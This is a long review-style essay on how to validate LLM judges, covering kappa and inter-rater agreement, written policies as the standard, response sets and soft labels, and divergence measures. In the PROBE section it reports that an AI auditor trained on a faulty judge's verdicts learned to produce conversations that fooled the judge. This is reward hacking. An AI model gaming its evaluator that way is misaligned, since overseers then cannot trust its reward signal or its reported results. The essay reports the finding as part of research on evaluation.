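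When people label according to their own opinions, a kappa of 0.20 may simply mean that their opinions differ, but when they are applying a rule, it means that the guidelines are faulty or that people misapplied them. High agreement doesn't guarantee that they applied the rule correctly, because 20 people could all misunderstand the same paragraph in the same way.

### Describing an object and judging a violation

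Even when people have a short, simple rule, their answers depend on the question they are asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

One group of participants saw the features but not the rule, and said which features were present. The researchers then applied the rule, counting an object as a violation if a participant had found any of the three features. Another group saw the rule, said whether the object violated it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Each rule had 2,000 objects, and 20 people labelled each object in each condition.

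People found more violations when they only described features, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Telling the describers what the labels were for, such as deciding whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space, did not remove the difference.

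The effect may be weaker for text. Differences were significant for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments, which is no more than chance would produce at the 5% threshold Balagopalan and colleagues used. The average shift for comments was still statistically significant, and the share of comments with a significant difference rose to about 10% when the describers knew the context.

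Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdict as the better target for a system meant to reproduce human judgment. This is harder to accept for someone who takes the text as the standard. If the code bans large dogs, a large dog violates it, so people in one of the groups must be wrong about some of the dogs. They may call too many dogs large when they are only describing them, or excuse some large dogs when they are judging violations. The experiment cannot show which, because "large" has no agreed threshold.

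An LLM judge follows the first procedure if it works through a checklist and flags an output when any box is ticked. It will tend to look too strict next to raters who gave a direct verdict. The drug-discovery judge fits this pattern. It withheld full marks because a table column was missing, though experts had noticed the gap and forgiven it.

Balagopalan and colleagues also argue that all the hate-speech groups in the earlier experiment were describing posts, since nobody had to decide whether a post violated a content policy. The 94% agreement with detailed guidelines may therefore not carry over to raters who know they are making that decision.

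### Three people and three models with the same document

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue that a definition precise enough to settle edge cases is too long for a person to keep in mind while labelling. They say people then fall back on intuition, while a model can reread the whole document for every item. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco's AI security business, which labels conversations for customers and has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

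They wrote a document for each category of harmful content, with required elements, decision logic, notes on borderline cases and worked examples. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. Human annotators and three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) then used the same documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table shows how often three raters were not unanimous on whether someone in the conversation was attempting to cause or obtain harm.

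| Category | Three people, splits per 1,000 | Three models, splits per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The people split on 118 of the conversations about non-violent crime, and the models on a little over 30. In the other two categories, the difference is only a few conversations, so the evidence that models are more consistent comes almost entirely from non-violent crime. That is also the broadest of the three categories, ranging from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing.

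A unanimous group can still be wrong, so Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which most of the annotators disagreed with most of the models. They found that annotators repeatedly made two kinds of mistake. Some marked a related category, such as financial harm, but left non-violent crime unmarked even though both applied. Others reacted to the surface of the conversation instead of following the written policy's decision logic, for example by flagging death threats with no identifiable target.

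These findings support the claim that a majority of raters can be wrong about a written rule. But the filing mistake may have come more from the labelling task than from people's ability to read. The annotators had to consider a whole set of categories for each conversation, while the models answered a separate yes-or-no question about each category. Giving people the same separate questions might have removed many of the 118 splits with little extra effort. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models' remaining advantage comes from applying the rules more consistently or from having the full text in front of them.

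The 91 rulings also have no independent confirmation. The people who decided which side had misread the documents were responsible for those documents. Cisco has not released them because they describe harmful behaviour in detail. If the text is the standard, outsiders need to see it to check a judge against it.

A further test used WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With only a paragraph defining harassment, GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harmful intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000. With the full document, they disagreed in 0.4. Some of this reduction may come from the document's many exclusions, such as fiction with no real target, because a narrower definition leads to fewer flags and leaves less to disagree about. Some categories had very few positive cases under the full definition, and harassment had the fewest, at 16.

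### Models that interpret the same rules differently

Other models have agreed much less about a different document. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The three evaluators judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it.

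Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. The pairwise figures imply that the three evaluators disagreed on about 416 responses per 1,000. That is about five times the rate for Cisco's three models on non-violent crime, and higher than the rate for Cisco's human annotators.

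The comparison exaggerates how badly models read. Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to force a choice between two legitimate values, and many of those they checked were among the ones on which models' answers differed most. The evaluators were also older models than Cisco's. Even so, all three evaluators had the complete text, and Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because they interpreted it differently, and few because they overlooked something in it.

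In one example, a parent who wants to homeschool asks for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provides one. The model o3 rated this compliant because the curriculum contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation because leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with the spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. Both readings are plausible, and a third evaluator would only have shown which reading was more common.

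### A judge that misapplied clear rules

Some judges that disagree with human raters have no defensible reading of the policy. In *PROBE*, the LLM judge disagreed with two annotators, both authors of the paper, who had agreed with each other almost perfectly. Their labels covered four policies for a flight-booking agent, including rules against revealing internal pricing codes and against changing a booking without the customer's explicit confirmation. The judge had the text of the relevant policy, the conversation and the record of the agent's tool calls. The table compares its verdicts with the labels the annotators agreed on.

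| | Annotators: violation | Annotators: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge found violations in 159 of 207 items (77%) and the annotators in 42 (20%). The judge's accuracy was (38 + 44) / 207, or about 40%, when a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 80%. Chance agreement was 0.77 × 0.20 + 0.23 × 0.80, or about 0.34, so kappa was:

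(0.396 − 0.341) / (1 − 0.341) ≈ 0.08

The judge caught 38 of the 42 violations, a recall (sensitivity) of about 90%. This is less impressive than it looks because the judge flagged 77% of all items, and flagging that many at random would catch about 77% of the violations. Only 24% of the judge's flags were correct.

If raters' labels are only evidence, the judge might in principle have been right and both authors wrong. The authors had also written the policies, so their near-perfect agreement may partly reflect a shared understanding that is not in the text. But the confirmation rule can be checked without relying on the judge or the authors, because a short program can look for booking changes that the customer had not confirmed beforehand. The program found none, and the agent hardly ever changed a booking. The judge was flagging violations of this rule in conversations where the agent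 had made no changes.

These errors also affected training, because the researchers had used the judge's verdicts as part of the reward for an AI auditor trained to provoke violations. During one training run, the auditor learned to produce conversations that fooled the judge. The number of violations that the judge flagged under the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, although the program confirmed none of them.

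The researchers then replaced the judge with programs for all four policies. A program may be a better standard than people or models for rules about what an agent did and when. Programs are harder to write for a rule such as mentioning an available upgrade, because an agent can word that in many ways.

### When all the models agree

One objection to relying on models as readers is that they may all agree because they share the same misreading. Models learn from much of the same text and may learn to interpret it in the same ways. Berlin and Swanda used models from different vendors for this reason, but accept that models of the same generation may still share biases their method would miss.

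*SpecEval* contains a case of this kind. Under one statement in OpenAI's specification, models should try to prevent imminent harm but avoid advice that could cause immediate physical injury if wrong, giving a disclaimer and generic advice instead. Several models responded to a dangerous situation with CPR instructions, and the LLM judge marked all of those responses as non-compliant.

The paper attributes these low scores both to the statement's wording and to judges following that wording narrowly at the expense of its spirit. A literal reader could defend the judges, since CPR instructions are specific advice and CPR can injure someone if done badly. A reader who looks to the purpose would pass the responses, because CPR may save the person's life. Both readers take the policy as the standard but disagree about whether its wording or its purpose should prevail when the two conflict. If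 every model on a panel read the policy equally literally, their scores would not reveal that it could be read another way.

Changing the policy is one way to test whether a judge applies it. Chakrabarti and colleagues made small edits to policies, such as removing one group from the list that a hate-speech policy protects, and relabelled the same posts. A judge that keeps flagging attacks on that group is using a definition of hate speech other than the written one. People need to establish the right answer only for the clause that changed, which is usually easier than ruling on a whole policy.

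Their evaluation used posts and policies that the model had not seen in training. The *CoPE* model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.91 on their own hate-speech set and 0.73 on harassment. GPT-4o scored 0.87 and 0.30. On harassment, every post that GPT-4o flagged was a violation, but it found only 17% of the violations, so a model can apply one policy well and another badly. However, the labels came largely from a tool built on GPT-4, and humans corrected them where the tool's labels under two wordings of a policy conflicted. Any misreading that the tool repeated under both wordings would have stayed in the labels.

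### Cases that the text does not settle

A more basic objection is that no policy can settle every case. Röttger and colleagues point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. In those cases, raters have to use their own judgment, however firmly the instructions discourage it.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows how agreement on most items can hide this problem. Two of the researchers labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky using its categories, with a kappa of 0.813. The team also gave models a policy of 177 rules and asked them to cite the passages that supported their verdicts. Two models tended to cite the same rules when they gave the same label, and different rules when their labels differed. Where one model labelled a post "rude" and the other "safe", the first more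 often cited the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it.

Two authors then independently chose the better decision in cases where the models disagreed. Their kappa was only 0.27, and it was 0.25 when they judged which model had better support in the policy, so consulting the policy did not bring them to agreement. Some drop is unsurprising because the disputed cases are the hard ones, but these are also the cases where an answer matters most for a validation study.

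The disagreements that remained in the Cisco study had a similar cause. The three leading models still disagreed 191 times on the real conversations. Most of the sampled cases were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. The ambiguous cases included role-play involving real people and slurs in educational contexts. To choose between the readings, a human reviewer would have to decide how suspicious to be of the user, which the document did not settle.

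Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by excluding policies that require a reader to infer an author's intentions or check whether a claim is true. They also required each policy to be clear enough that independent readers' labels would match with an F1 score of at least 0.9. The written policy is then a workable standard, but only when people already read it alike. This approach therefore still uses human agreement to decide whether a policy is clear enough to replace human agreement as the standard.

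Some policies also contain rules that cannot all be satisfied at once. Zhang and colleagues found scenarios in which a user asked for information that might be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Answering violated a safety principle and refusing violated the instruction to assume good intentions, so no verdict on the individual response could resolve the conflict.

### Using disagreement to amend the policy

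Supporters of the view can reply that gaps in the policy are repairable, and that disagreement shows where they are. If two careful readers cite different clauses, neither has to be wrong, and the policy's author can decide which clause takes priority and add that to the text. On this view, settling the disagreement by majority vote would waste information that could improve the policy.

Chakrabarti and colleagues call their version of this process binocular labeling:

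1. People write a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An automated labelling tool applies both versions to the same posts.
3. People review only the posts that received different labels, and decide which label follows the original policy more faithfully.
4. They revise the policy to remove the ambiguity, then repeat the process until the two sets of labels reach an F1 score above 0.9.

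The method saves a lot of labelling because nobody has to review the posts on which the two versions agree. But it measures only whether one tool gives consistent labels under two wordings, so human reviewers never see a misreading that occurs under both.

Berlin and Swanda compare different models instead. When the models disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a section of the document and drafts a change, which a person accepts, modifies or rejects. The models then label the same conversations again to check that the change worked and caused no new problems. The researchers say some proposed changes still mislead human reviewers.

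*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) tested two remedies for ambiguous rules, both borrowed from law, on 5,000 WildChat scenarios. The first revises the rules, as a government agency does when it turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. The second tells the models how to interpret the rules, much as conventions for reading statutes guide courts. Both made the verdicts of a panel of models significantly more consistent.

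More consistent verdicts are not necessarily better. A company could eliminate most disagreement about medical advice by banning any mention of a drug's dose, but its judges would then consistently flag a chatbot for repeating the instructions on a packet of paracetamol. He et al. note that lawmakers sometimes deliberately leave a standard broad so that it can cover situations they did not foresee.

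Adding rules also makes a policy harder to apply. In the Cisco study, the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus 4.6 more often than the leading models did, and in 93% of those cases Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not. Nano tended to react to harmful keywords and ignore the exclusions that followed them. A company that validates a policy with a large model and then uses a smaller one may lose much of the benefit of careful drafting.

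### Who decides what the policy means

If the written policy is the standard, researchers have to say whose interpretation counts when the wording allows more than one. Each amendment to the policy also requires someone to choose between readings. Majority voting is at least a simple rule for making that choice, even if it is sometimes the wrong one.

The number of evaluators required to find a problem can change a headline result. Zhang and colleagues counted scenarios in which all five OpenAI models failed to comply with the company's specification. Among the scenarios where the models' answers differed most, the rate was 9.7% when a majority of the three evaluators had to find a problem with each response, and 49.4% for the same responses and specification when one evaluator was enough.

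*SpecEval* proposes, as a minimum, that a company's model should satisfy the company's own specification when another instance of that model judges it. Anthropic's models scored 0.82 on this test, OpenAI's 0.76 and Google's 0.64, each against a different specification. A developer can't easily dismiss a low score as an outsider's misreading, but a high score is less persuasive because the tendencies that produced an answer may also lead the model to excuse it.

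Whoever writes a policy has the best claim to decide what it will mean from now on. The airline can say whether a cancellation counts as forbidden if the agent reverses it a minute later. But a company that judges its own past compliance has an interest in the answer, and could excuse violations by clarifying the text after it sees the results. Independent auditors have less reason to be lenient, but they have no authority to fill gaps in someone else's rules, and they may not have access to those rules. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues gave the models the rules of an automated labelling service that Bluesky uses.

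Legal systems deal with this by dividing the work. Legislatures write laws, agencies issue guidance, courts hear appeals, and earlier rulings constrain later ones. Courts can also set aside a literal reading that leads to a result no reasonable person would endorse, which is roughly what was needed in the CPR case. He and colleagues argue that the methods for training AI models on written principles have no comparable safeguards and no record of what the drafters intended.

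A validation study can do some of this without setting up a court. It can fix the version of the policy before anyone sees the judge's verdicts, have someone other than the model's developer rule on disputed items, and publish each ruling with the clause supporting it. It can then report the judge's accuracy on the items the policy settles and the share of items it leaves unsettled. For the unsettled items, whoever rules on them is adding to the policy, and other reasonable people might have added something different.

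## The view that the spread of human judgments is the standard

If a policy leaves an item unsettled, two careful people can give different verdicts without either being wrong. Supporters conclude that such an item has no single correct label for an LLM judge to match. If 60% of people would call the excuse in the shift item unreasonable and 40% would call it reasonable, the judge should reproduce that split.

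A majority label discards the spread of human judgments. An excuse that 51% of people reject gets the same label as one that 99% reject, and an LLM judge that confidently calls both unreasonable is scored as correct on both. Yet a developer might want a chatbot to criticise the second excuse and stay neutral about the first.

A single rater can also be undecided between ratings. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which more than one rating is reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, traces it to missing context or poorly defined concepts.

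### Forced choices and response sets

Most validation studies use forced choice, in which each rater has to pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, which contains every label the rater considers reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, a rater can then answer "yes", "no" or both.

One argument is that when raters must pick a single label, their choice reflects both which labels they find reasonable and how they choose between them. Two people may both think that a chatbot's reply could count as a violation or as compliant, but one passes it to give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and the other flags it to be safe.

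Suppose a policy bans offensive language, and a chatbot quotes a slur to explain its history. The table shows invented answers from a large group of human raters and from many runs of two LLM judges.

| | Raters | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "violation" is reasonable | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Only "no violation" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Both are reasonable | 50% | 50% | 0% |
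| Choose "violation" when forced | 30% | 60% | 30% |

When raters who accept both labels have to pick one, a fifth of them choose "violation". They make up 10% of all raters, and another 20% accept only "violation", so 30% choose it in total. Judge X has the same response sets as the raters, but when it accepts both labels it chooses "violation" four fifths of the time, so it chooses "violation" 60% of the time overall. A standard study would mark Judge X wrong because its most common label is "violation" and the raters' is "no violation". Judge Y would get a perfect score, although it never gives both labels.

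Suppose a website for children removes any reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call a violation. It would remove this reply, since 70% of the raters' response sets include "violation". It would make the same decision using Judge X's response sets. But it would keep the reply if it relied on Judge Y, which did better in the standard study, because only 30% of Judge Y's response sets include "violation".

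Collecting more forced choices would not reveal the problem. If 30% of raters choose "violation", it could be that nobody accepts both labels, or that everybody accepts both and 30% happened to pick "violation". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning each possible response set has its own option. Adding "maybe" to a yes-or-no question does this if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

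### Hard, soft and multi-label targets

Researchers can combine the raters' answers in four ways, and each requires a different measure of agreement. In the table, the first number in each pair is for "violation" and the second for "no violation".

| Target | What raters give | Value for this reply | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | One label | [0, 1] | Accuracy, kappa or alpha |
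| Soft label | One label | [0.3, 0.7] | A distance between distributions |
| Hard response set | All reasonable labels | [1, 1] | Coverage, such as whether the judge's label is in the set |
| Soft response set | All reasonable labels | [0.7, 0.8] | Mean squared error |

The hard response set keeps every label that at least a chosen share of raters accept (half, in this example). Both the hard and soft response sets are multi-label targets, because more than one label can count as right. The numbers in the soft response set add up to more than 1 because half of the raters accept both labels.

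Guerdan and colleagues favour the soft response set. To compare it with a judge's, they square the difference for each label, add up the squares and average the result over all items. On this reply, Judge X's error is 0 and Judge Y's is (0.7 − 0.3)² + (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.17.

### Distances between distributions

For soft labels, a common measure is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions by measuring how far each is from their average. If P is the raters' distribution, Q is the judge's and M is the average of the two, the formula is:

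JS = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P(c) × log₂[P(c) / M(c)]

The sum runs over all labels c. With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common.

For the reply that quotes a slur, P is [0.3, 0.7] and Judge X's forced choices give a Q of [0.6, 0.4], so M is [0.45, 0.55]. The two KL terms are 0.068 and 0.065, and JS is about 0.07. A judge that always answered "no violation" would have a Q of [0, 1] and a JS of about 0.17. That judge matches the majority label every time, but its answers are further from the raters' distribution than Judge X's.

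KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which researchers also use directly to compare the raters with the judge. The result depends on which distribution comes first. With the raters first, it becomes infinite if the judge never gives a label that some raters gave, so it heavily penalizes ignoring a minority. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first. Like plain kappa, neither measure accounts for the order of scores.

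Judge Y has a JS of 0 on this reply because its forced choices have the same distribution as the raters'. Its response sets are wrong, but a distance between soft labels can't show this.

### Tests on 11 rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues compared these measures on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and relevance, with nine commercial LLMs as judges. They selected a judge with each measure, then tested how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judges selected through standard validation with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

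Soft labels did not always prevent this. When the researchers chose a judge of fluency by one version of KL divergence, they got GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its estimate of the share of fluent outputs was 28 percentage points further off than that of the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

However, these results depend on an assumption about human raters that the researchers did not test. The datasets contained only the raters' forced choices, so the researchers modelled the missing response sets with a single number, β. For toxicity, β is the chance that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers estimated β for the LLM judges, which had answered both forced-choice and response-set questions, and then tried values from the range of those estimates for people.

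In an earlier version of the paper, the best judge of toxicity depended on people's β. The standard method selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the right choice if β was 0. If β was 0.3, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Sonnet's consistency with human decisions was 34.5% lower. The researchers considered 0.3 plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44. But three other judges had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and all five values came from LLMs rather than people.

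The 31% is therefore the largest loss under a range of assumptions. The experiments more firmly support the claim that models differ in how they choose between two labels they accept. On the fluency task, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. If people also differ from models in this way, some of the disagreement in a standard study will come from forcing both to choose a single label.

Guerdan and colleagues mainly recommend specifying the task fully where possible and collecting response sets otherwise. Researchers who already have a forced-choice dataset can ask raters for both a forced choice and a response set on a small part of it. In the paper's experiments, about 100 of these paired answers were enough to choose judges nearly as well as full response sets did. If even that is impossible, the paper's first suggestion is to use KL divergence with the raters' distribution, while the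 notes published with its code recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Response sets may take raters longer when a question has many options. On a yes-or-no question, they may be easier because a rater who finds both answers reasonable doesn't have to choose between them. But raters could tick both boxes on every item, which would make the labels useless for telling judges apart. Guerdan and colleagues reply that a forced choice would only hide the raters' uncertainty. If nearly all raters accept both answers on nearly every item, the sensible response is to rewrite the question.

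### High scores and divided raters

Researchers who have only ordinary labels can still check whether a judge does worse on clear items than on divided ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, did this with MNLI, a set of 10,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, five people had labelled whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and its label was the most common of its 20 answers.

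| Split among the five raters | Share of items | Alpha between raters | Alpha between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5–0 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4–1 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 3–2 or closer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the judge seems to agree with people slightly more than people agree with each other. But it gave a different label on 11% of the items where all five people agreed. The divided items hide this weakness because people agree so little on them that almost any judge looks good in comparison. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations, where a judge that answered at random could seem as good as a person if enough items were divided.

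But the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 exaggerates the judge's weakness, because selecting unanimous items guarantees that the raters score 1.00. A fairer test sets one rater aside and uses the items on which the other four agree. The published figures imply that the fifth rater matches the other four on about 92% of these items, and the judge matches them on 88%. The judge is still worse than a person on clear items, but by four points instead of 11. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the same calculation gives 91% for the fifth rater and 80% for the judge, so the judge's weakness there is substantial.

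Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with people separately for items with different levels of human agreement. This is useful for normative items too, because a judge that contradicts five people about an obvious threat has a different problem from one that takes a side on a borderline insult.

They also propose a version of Jensen–Shannon divergence for datasets with few raters per item. It groups items by their majority label or median score, pools all the human ratings in each group, and compares them with the judge's pooled ratings. The result is the average divergence across groups, weighted by group size.

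Plotting the same groups revealed a problem with Mistral Large, whose coherence scores for summaries had an alpha of 0.49 with the human median. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the median human score was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

Pooling can also conceal errors. Suppose five raters unanimously pass 100 replies and split 3–2 to pass another 100. A judge run five times on each reply might split 3–2 on the clear replies and unanimously pass the divided ones. Both sets of pooled ratings would contain 20% violations, so the divergence would be 0 even though the judge was wrong about which replies were contentious. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise using the measure alongside separate figures for clear and divided items.

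### Whether judges reproduce the spread

Running a judge repeatedly may not reproduce the spread of human judgments. On the most divided MNLI items, the raters' alpha was 0.04, but the alpha between repeated answers from Claude 3 Sonnet was 0.93, even though Elangovan and colleagues had set the model's sampling to encourage variation. A judge this consistent gives the same label almost every time to an item that divides people nearly evenly, so it fails on this view even if that label is the majority's.

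The probabilities that a model assigns to each label may contain more information than the answers it gives when asked repeatedly. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) used these probabilities to measure the uncertainty of four small open models on four content-moderation datasets. All the models were less certain about posts on which people disagreed more. This is encouraging, but a judge can be less certain about those posts and still misestimate the proportion of people who would choose each label.

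Lai and colleagues also counted "ghost predictions", labels that no human rater gave the item. This is a modest test, because a judge passes by choosing any label that at least one rater gave. The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they failed, so a judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether anyone would agree with it.

The rate of ghost predictions, or labels that no rater gave, depends partly on the number of raters. In the dataset with about 32 raters per item, people used 92% of the possible labels on an average item, so a random judge would make ghost predictions 8% of the time. In another dataset, with about six raters per item, people used 35% of the labels, so a random judge would make ghost predictions 65% of the time. Some ghost predictions in the second dataset may be labels that a seventh or eighth rater would have given.

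### Showing judges what people said

Another way to bring human variation into a judge's verdicts is to include people's labels and reasons in its prompt. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PrivacyAlign*, using messages that AI agents write for users and that may disclose private information. In one case, an agent asked a foundation to fund a health fair and mentioned the applicant organisation's bank balance. Whether this is acceptable depends on what people expect a funder to know.

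The dataset has 1,350 pairs of agent responses and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Annotators said whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, which response they preferred, and why. Their average kappa was 0.56 on leaks and 0.12 on omissions.

Tamber and colleagues then had four LLM judges label new responses to the same prompts, with and without the human annotations of the original pair of responses. The annotations raised the average kappa between judges from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions, and every pair of judges agreed more.

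This rise in agreement is evidence that the judges used the annotations, but it does not validate them. Annotations in a prompt act as instructions, so four judges that read the same annotations would probably agree more even if the annotators had all made the same mistake.

To validate the LLM judgments, the researchers compared them with their own labels on 60 responses from 30 items. The table shows the average kappas.

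| | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Judges without annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Judges with annotations of the other response in the pair | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Judges with annotations of both responses | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Majority label of the annotators | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Tamber and colleagues treat the second row as closest to actual use, because judges normally score responses that nobody has annotated. In the third row, the judges were given human labels for the response they were judging. The improvement in the second row is in the expected direction but uncertain, because a single kappa from 60 responses has a standard error of about 0.11.

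These figures are also weak evidence of whether the judges reproduced the spread of opinion. The prompt listed each annotator's labels and reasons separately, with instructions to treat them as guidance and not as the truth, so the judges had access to any disagreement. But each judge had to give one verdict, which the researchers compared with one label. They acknowledge that people may legitimately have different privacy norms, and that combining their preferences can hide this.

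### Distributions from a few raters

A practical objection to this view is that three to five raters cannot show how opinion is distributed. If 30% of people would choose "violation", three raters will all agree 37% of the time, which makes a divided item look clear. Using 30 raters per item would make most validation sets far smaller or far more expensive.

Researchers can get around much of this by using squared error. If p is the true share of people who choose "violation", q is the judge's estimate and n is the number of raters, the expected squared difference between the judge's estimate and the raters' observed share is:

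(p − q)² + p(1 − p) / n

The second term is the noise from having few raters. It is the same for every judge, so it does not change which judge has the lowest expected error. With enough items, squared error can therefore identify the judge closest to the true distribution even if each item has only one randomly chosen rater.

Jensen–Shannon divergence lacks this property, so its values are hard to interpret when there are few raters. On an item where the true split is 30% to 70%, a judge that outputs exactly that split would have an average divergence of about 0.09 from the observed labels of three raters. The judge that always outputs "no violation" would average about 0.20. The first judge still scores better, but its divergence is far from 0 even though it made no error.

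Squared error helps compare judges over a whole dataset, but it doesn't help find the items on which people are most divided. Finding them still requires many raters per item, at least on a sample.

### Whose judgments count

The answer also depends on who the raters are. Suppose 60% of the people targeted by a slur would call the reply that quotes it a violation, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 24% of raters would call it a violation if a tenth of the pool belonged to the targeted group, and 40% would if half did. The judge would have to give different answers to match the two pools, even though each group's views are the same in both.

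The majority label would be "no violation" in both pools, so it depends less on who is in the pool than the distribution does. Defenders of the spread can reply that the majority label is stable because it ignores the targeted group in both cases. A distribution at least shows how the choice of pool affects the result, and researchers can report it separately for each group, as the group-wise replacement tests do for agreement.

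Lai and colleagues found that their four models were consistently less aligned with some demographic groups than with others, so a judge's score could rise or fall with the mix of raters. Most rater pools are also chosen for convenience. The annotators in *PrivacyAlign* lived in more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English, and Tamber and colleagues warn that the annotators' norms may not represent those of users elsewhere.

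Whose judgments to collect depends on the purpose. A company that wants to predict complaints should sample its users, while one testing a rule meant to protect a particular group has reason to ask more people from that group. Someone has to make this choice before seeing the distribution, so it can't be based on the judgments collected. Some differences within a pool aren't worth reproducing because they come from mistakes, but labels alone aren't enough to distinguish those from differences in values.

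### When the decision is yes or no

A moderator who is given a distribution still has to decide whether to remove a reply. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the judge should supply the distribution and its users should set the threshold for removal. The reply that quotes a slur has "violation" in 70% of response sets. A website for children that removes anything above 30% would take it down, and a history archive with a threshold of 90% would keep it. The two sites could use the same judge and still decide differently, which a single majority label would not allow.

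Thresholds have their own problems, because a small error can change how an item close to the threshold is classified. In the earlier version of Guerdan and colleagues' study, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the share of comments that counted as toxic at a threshold of one half. Under the model, the only comments that could have crossed the threshold were those that between 47% and 50% of raters had called toxic. So many may have crossed it because a small number of ratings can easily tie.

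The case for reproducing the whole distribution is also weaker if a judge has only one use. Guerdan and colleagues assume that researchers don't yet know how others will use the judge, which is realistic for a public benchmark. A company that has already settled on a threshold can check how often the judge and the raters fall on the same side of it. For that company, a judge that gives a figure of 95% where the raters' figure is 70% is as good as one that gives 70%, as long as both figures are on the same side of the threshold.

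## The view that agreement does not show validity

An LLM judge could match the majority label, or even reproduce the spread of opinion, without responding to what makes an action wrong or a reply non-compliant. For example, the replies that people flag in a validation set may share an unfriendly tone. A judge that reacts to the tone will agree with them, but it will miss new replies that break the rule in a friendly tone. On this view, researchers have to rule out this kind of error before they call a judge valid, and they can't do that with an agreement score.

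Philosophers and AI researchers have made a similar argument about models that give moral advice. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mostly test whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios.

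*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares predicting people's moral judgements with predicting their answers to maths questions. A perfect predictor of those answers would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers bigger, so its accuracy would not show that it was good at maths.

The comparison is less convincing on ethical items, where no proof can show that people are mistaken. But the view doesn't require a moral truth beyond what people think, because people already consider some features irrelevant. Hardly anyone believes that length makes an excuse better. A judge that favours long excuses is therefore wrong by its raters' own standards, even if it matches most of their labels.

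### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon and colleagues collected reasons as well as verdicts for their 500 ethical items. The three strongest models, the frontier models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority label just over 88% of the time. The study also included four weaker open models.

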